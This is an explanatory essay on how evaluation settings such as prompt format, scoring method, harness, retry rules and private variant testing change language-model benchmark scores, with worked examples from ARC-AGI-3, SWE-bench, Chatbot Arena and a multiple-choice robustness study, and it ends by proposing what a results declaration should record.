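Parameter Golf's participants trained their own models, so OpenAI could check an entry by training it again. Most people who report a language model's score are testing a model that somebody else has already trained, and often they can reach it only through a company's online service. They can't change its learning rate or its number of layers. But they do choose the settings of the test itself, and these can change the score a great deal:

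| Setting | What the tester chooses |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The instructions and layout around each question |
| Worked examples | How many solved questions the prompt includes, and which ones |
| Answer extraction | How the scoring program finds the answer in the model's output |
| Sampling temperature | How much randomness goes into picking each word |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works on a problem before answering |
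| Number of attempts | How many tries the model gets, and which one counts |
| Tools | Whether the model can run code, search the web or open files |
| Time limits | When an unfinished attempt ends, as in the Terminal-Bench dispute |
| Harness | The software that presents the test items, manages what the model remembers between steps, and scores the answers |

Testers can tune these settings as they would tune a learning rate. A trial is then one evaluation of one configuration, without training. Someone who rewords a prompt 20 times and keeps the version with the best score has run a search of 20 trials, though they may not think of it as tuning.

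### Twelve models under 26 configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much such choices matter in multiple-choice tests. It covered 12 models with downloadable weights and 3,679 questions from the standard benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and ARC. ARC here is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below.

Each model answered every question in 26 configurations. In 24 of them, the model wrote an answer and the harness read it. These configurations combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats, which differed in details such as whether letters or digits labelled the options. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the harness calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The temperature was zero throughout,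 so random sampling does not explain the differences.

One configuration, with lettered options in their original order and a written answer, served as the reference. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Reference score | Lowest score | Highest score | Correct reference answers that were wrong in another configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
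| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% | 80.6% |
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7% | 39.5% | 60.8% | 81.8% |

Averaged over all 12 models, 85% of the answers that were correct in the reference configuration were wrong in at least one other. No model got more than 21.5% of the questions right in all 26 configurations.

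These figures sound worse than they are, because a single failure in 26 is enough to count an answer as unstable. The scoring method also had the largest effect. When only the scoring method varied, models got an average of 31% of the questions right every time, compared with 40% when only the prompt format varied and 60% when only the order of the options did. The lowest score for gemma4-31b is close to the 25% that guessing would give. A careful tester would suspect that the harness was measuring the model incorrectly. But Parupudi points out that likelihood scoring is the default in widely used evaluation code and that papers often don't state their scoring method, so someone could publish such a score in good faith.

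The rankings changed too. Four models came first in at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. The model mixtral-8x7b was eleventh in the reference configuration and first in another. Still, two models between them took first place in 24 of the 26 configurations, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two winners each came first once, with leads of one and three questions.

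Parupudi also compared neighbouring models in the reference ranking on the questions that both answered stably, meaning always correctly or always incorrectly. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results on these questions, four differed on a single question, and the other two had differences that cancelled out. Parupudi correctly concludes that the order of neighbouring models depends on unstable questions, but that doesn't make the order arbitrary. If one model answers a question correctly in 25 configurations and its neighbour in only two, the question counts as unstable for both, but the results are still good evidence that the first model is better.

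Short versions of benchmarks may be even more sensitive to the configuration. Organisers often build them from the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. In this study, these questions were unstable for 96% of models, compared with 85% for all questions. With 100 questions chosen this way, an average of 5.7 models could come first in some configuration, compared with 5.1 for 100 random questions.

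Picking the best of the 26 configurations would have raised a model's score by 1.5 points or less over the reference in 10 of 12 cases, while the worst configuration lowered it by 34 points on average. A tester could therefore distort a comparison much more by choosing a bad setup for a rival than by carefully tuning their own model. Weak AdamW baselines were likewise behind many claimed speedups.

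Even the reference configuration contained a hard-coded choice. The program that loaded TruthfulQA put the correct answer first in all 679 questions, which would help any model that tends to pick the first option. Parupudi disclosed this, shuffled the options in five of the six orders, and recalculated the main results without TruthfulQA.

### Choosing a prompt on the reported items

A tester who tries many prompts and reports only the best score benefits from luck, as a team does when it keeps the best of many training runs. Suppose the default prompt has a true accuracy of 70%, and ten reworded prompts each have a true accuracy of 69%. If each measurement has a random error of one point, the best of the ten will score about 70.5% on average. The tester will report a gain of half a point, even though the reworded prompt lowers true accuracy by one point.

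Zhang and colleagues call this the winner's curse. They argue that the number worth knowing is how well the whole tuning procedure does on new items, which they define as

θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))]

Here D is the set of items used for tuning, B is the tuning budget, and â(B; D) is the prompt that the search returns. W is a new item, and μ is the average score of that prompt on that item. E averages over possible tuning sets, new items and the randomness of the search. θ(B) is therefore the score to expect from running the same search again and using the prompt it finds.

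Their correction, called SIREN, starts once the search is over:

1. The tester freezes a shortlist of candidate prompts and takes a pool of items that the search did not use.
2. The tester splits the pool into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Each prompt gets a weight based on its score on the scoring part.
4. The tester uses these weights to average the prompts' scores on the held-out part.
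5. The tester repeats this with other splits and averages the results.

A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items. This takes little computation because the tester doesn't have to repeat the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that this kind of reporting can overturn the conclusion that a tuned prompt beat the default. This may be partly due to how SIREN weights the prompts. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores s, as a fraction between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to e^s. Three prompts scoring 80%, 75% and 70% would get weights of about 35%, 33% and 32%. SIREN would then report about 75.2%, which is close to a plain average, although someone who used the best prompt would get 80%. The researchers acknowledge that the expected score of their weighted rule may differ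 from that of the prompt the search returns, and the method allows weights that favor higher-scoring prompts more strongly.

Many leaderboards could instead choose prompts on validation items and score them on separate test items, as is usual for other settings. SIREN is more useful when the pool of items is small, because it can use every item for both choosing and scoring, though never for both in the same split.

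### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out. Its score depends on how many levels the model finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people. *Results*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

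ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, describes two setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's provider designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation.

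ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the costs to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
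| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three points with the adapter. The published 99.9% is the best of six scores that average 98.3%, so choosing the effort level after seeing the scores added at most a point or two.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, features the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both numbers on launch day.

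OpenAI argued for the higher number five weeks before GPT-6, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It had found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because its own products use them.

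The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. A shared interface prevents a company from winning through better supporting software. But identical settings can suit one model better than another, just as a shared weight decay would have favoured one optimiser. For example, a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more performance when the harness discards that reasoning.

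The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with Anthropic's own adapter, behind GPT-6.2 at 100%.

Which score to use therefore depends on the question. The 100% is more useful for a company that wants to build a product on GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's memory features, while the 70.3% is more useful for comparing models from different companies with the same minimal interface. Neither score predicts how the model would perform with a third harness.

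Readers need scores from the same kind of harness to measure progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard one and 99.9% with a different one. The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is about 92 points, but 37 of those points come from the change of harness. ARC Prize's testing policy now requires scores from each harness to be reported separately and clearly labeled.

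A harness can also include a rule for retries. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and use that program to plan. For the 99% result, Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Claude Fable 5 played that game too, and the higher score counted.

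Such a rule raises the average even if the second model is no better than the first. Suppose each attempt at a game is equally likely to score 60 or 90, so one attempt averages 75. Trying again after every 60 and keeping the better score raises the average to 82.5. Zeng and colleagues declared their rule, so readers know that the score came from two models and a retry rule, which they could not have learned from "99%" and the name of one model. Zeng and colleagues also stated that ARC Prize had not verified the result.

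### Missing labels on SWE-bench

Entries on SWE-bench Verified often lack much more basic information. Only 61 of the 134 entries had a single usable label for the underlying model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* had to standardise the model names by hand and infer each entry's scaffold from the entry's title. A scaffold is the software that steers a model through a task, including the tools and the method for finding relevant files. Submitters supply the scaffold, and the benchmark's official harness grades the agent's repairs.

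The missing information matters because scores vary widely between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds, and those entries solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range for models that appeared with at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard spanned only 8.8 points.

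The ranking of the scaffolds also depended on the model. Epam-ai-run did better than agentless with one model and worse with another, and the gap between them shifted by 15.1 points.

These comparisons use whatever teams chose to submit, so they don't prove that the scaffolds caused the differences. A team with a better scaffold may also have spent longer tuning its prompts. This uncertainty comes partly from poor declarations, because the public records don't show how much each team tuned.

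The small gaps between the top entries are hard to interpret even with perfect labels. The two leading entries solved 396 tasks each. The researchers compared adjacent entries in the top thirty, task by task, and found that none of the 29 differences was statistically significant.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. This was possible on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asking which is better.

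In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that a few companies could privately test several unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and choose which score to publish. They found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best would have scored about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. A rival that tested only one version would be at a disadvantage for a reason that readers of the leaderboard could not see.

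The site's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and available to all providers, and that the tests helped companies find the versions people preferred. This is a reasonable defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify leaving out how many variants a company tried. Votes cast after the release are fresh data, so scoring a model only on those votes can remove the effect of lucky early votes, but not the advantage of choosing from more variants.

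A related problem had come up earlier in April 2025, the month the paper appeared. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the version that people could download. The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they updated their policies. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would ban withdrawing scores after private tests and set a public limit on the number of variants each company can test.

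### Why re-running is harder

A leaderboard organiser with the code and data for the leaf classifier can train it again years later, but may be unable to re-run a language model behind an online service. Companies retire old models, and once they do, outsiders can't run them. A company can also change the model or the surrounding software without changing the product's name.

Three SWE-bench submissions listed under the same scaffold and model names, but made on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* attributes the differences to changes in the scaffold. An outsider who tried to reproduce the 198 with a later version of the scaffold could easily get a very different score and wrongly conclude that the original was false.

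Cost is another obstacle. The 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra in the table above cost about $358,500 in total, and five repeats of the cheapest one would cost nearly $87,000. ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation once and to spend no more than $10,000 on it, although all 12 Astra runs cost more than that. Readers can't tell from a single run how much the score would vary if the run were repeated. ARC Prize also warns that timeouts can prevent it from completing a test, especially at high reasoning effort, and promises to say when it omits a result for this reason.

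Outsiders also can't repeat a test without the questions. ARC Prize keeps its main test set unpublished so that nobody can train on it, and it requires model providers not to retain the questions they receive. Readers therefore have to trust ARC Prize's own run.

ARC Prize re-runs selected open-source submissions on new data. The submitter provides a program that starts with one click and finishes within 12 hours. The organisers review the code, replace the public tasks with unpublished ones and run the program. They accept the new score if it is within 3 percentage points of the public score for ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

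The 15-point limit is generous. ARC Prize expects scores on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games to be higher than on the public games, because the public games are harder. A program that scored 60% on the public games and 46% on the unpublished games would still pass, even though overfitting to the public games would cause such a drop. A limit that allowed large rises but only small drops would catch more of these cases.

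Models with downloadable weights avoid some of these problems, since nobody can withdraw or change a copy that a reviewer has saved. This is one reason Parupudi could change only the configuration.

### What the declaration should add

A declaration for a test of a language model still needs the layers described earlier, from the final values to the earlier exploration. It also has to record details that would be obvious or unnecessary for a model the submitter trained. For an invented coding agent, these might be:

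| Detail | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated identifier used in each request, as well as the product name |
| Date and service | 3 to 5 November 2026, through the developer's own service |
| Harness and scaffold | The commit hash of each, with a list of changed defaults |
| Prompt and model settings | The full prompt text, two worked examples, high reasoning effort, default temperature |
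| Attempts | One per task, with a repeat only if the service failed before the agent started |
| Tools and limits | A command line but no web access, and 30 minutes per task |
| Tuning | 12 prompts compared on 100 separate tasks, with one kept |
| Records | The result and full transcript of every attempt, including failures and repeats |

The date of a run matters even when the model version is exact, because the service around the model may have changed. The rule for repeating attempts also needs to be precise enough to distinguish repeats that correct a technical fault, such as a network failure, from repeats that give the model another try after a wrong answer.

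ARC Prize already publishes many of these settings. Its public configuration files list each model's name, reasoning level and token limits (caps on the amount of text). By default, models get no extra tools such as web search or code execution, and the files list any exceptions. For ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes replays that show what the model did in each game.

Transcripts let reviewers check some things without running the model again. Reviewers can apply a different answer-extraction rule to the saved outputs, count the attempts that ran out of time, or see whether an agent found the solution online. After a company retires a model, the transcripts may be the only remaining evidence of how the model got its score.

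A list of right and wrong answers is less useful than the model's original outputs but much better than a single total. SWE-bench publishes the result for every task, so researchers could compare neighbouring entries without running any agents. Parupudi released the same kind of record for all 26 configurations, and anyone can recalculate the study's figures from it in about ten seconds. But these records show only whether each answer was marked correct. To find out whether the harness misread gemma4-31b's answers in the run that scored 30.6%, a reviewer would need the original outputs or the probabilities the model gave to each option.

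Transcripts can also be incomplete. Even ARC Prize cannot see the model's reasoning in the setup with which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, so no published record can include it. A submitter could also hand over only the best of several sets of transcripts, as with Parameter Golf's logs. On a benchmark with unpublished questions, releasing the full transcripts would reveal the questions. The organisers could instead keep the transcripts private and let an outside reviewer inspect a random sample.
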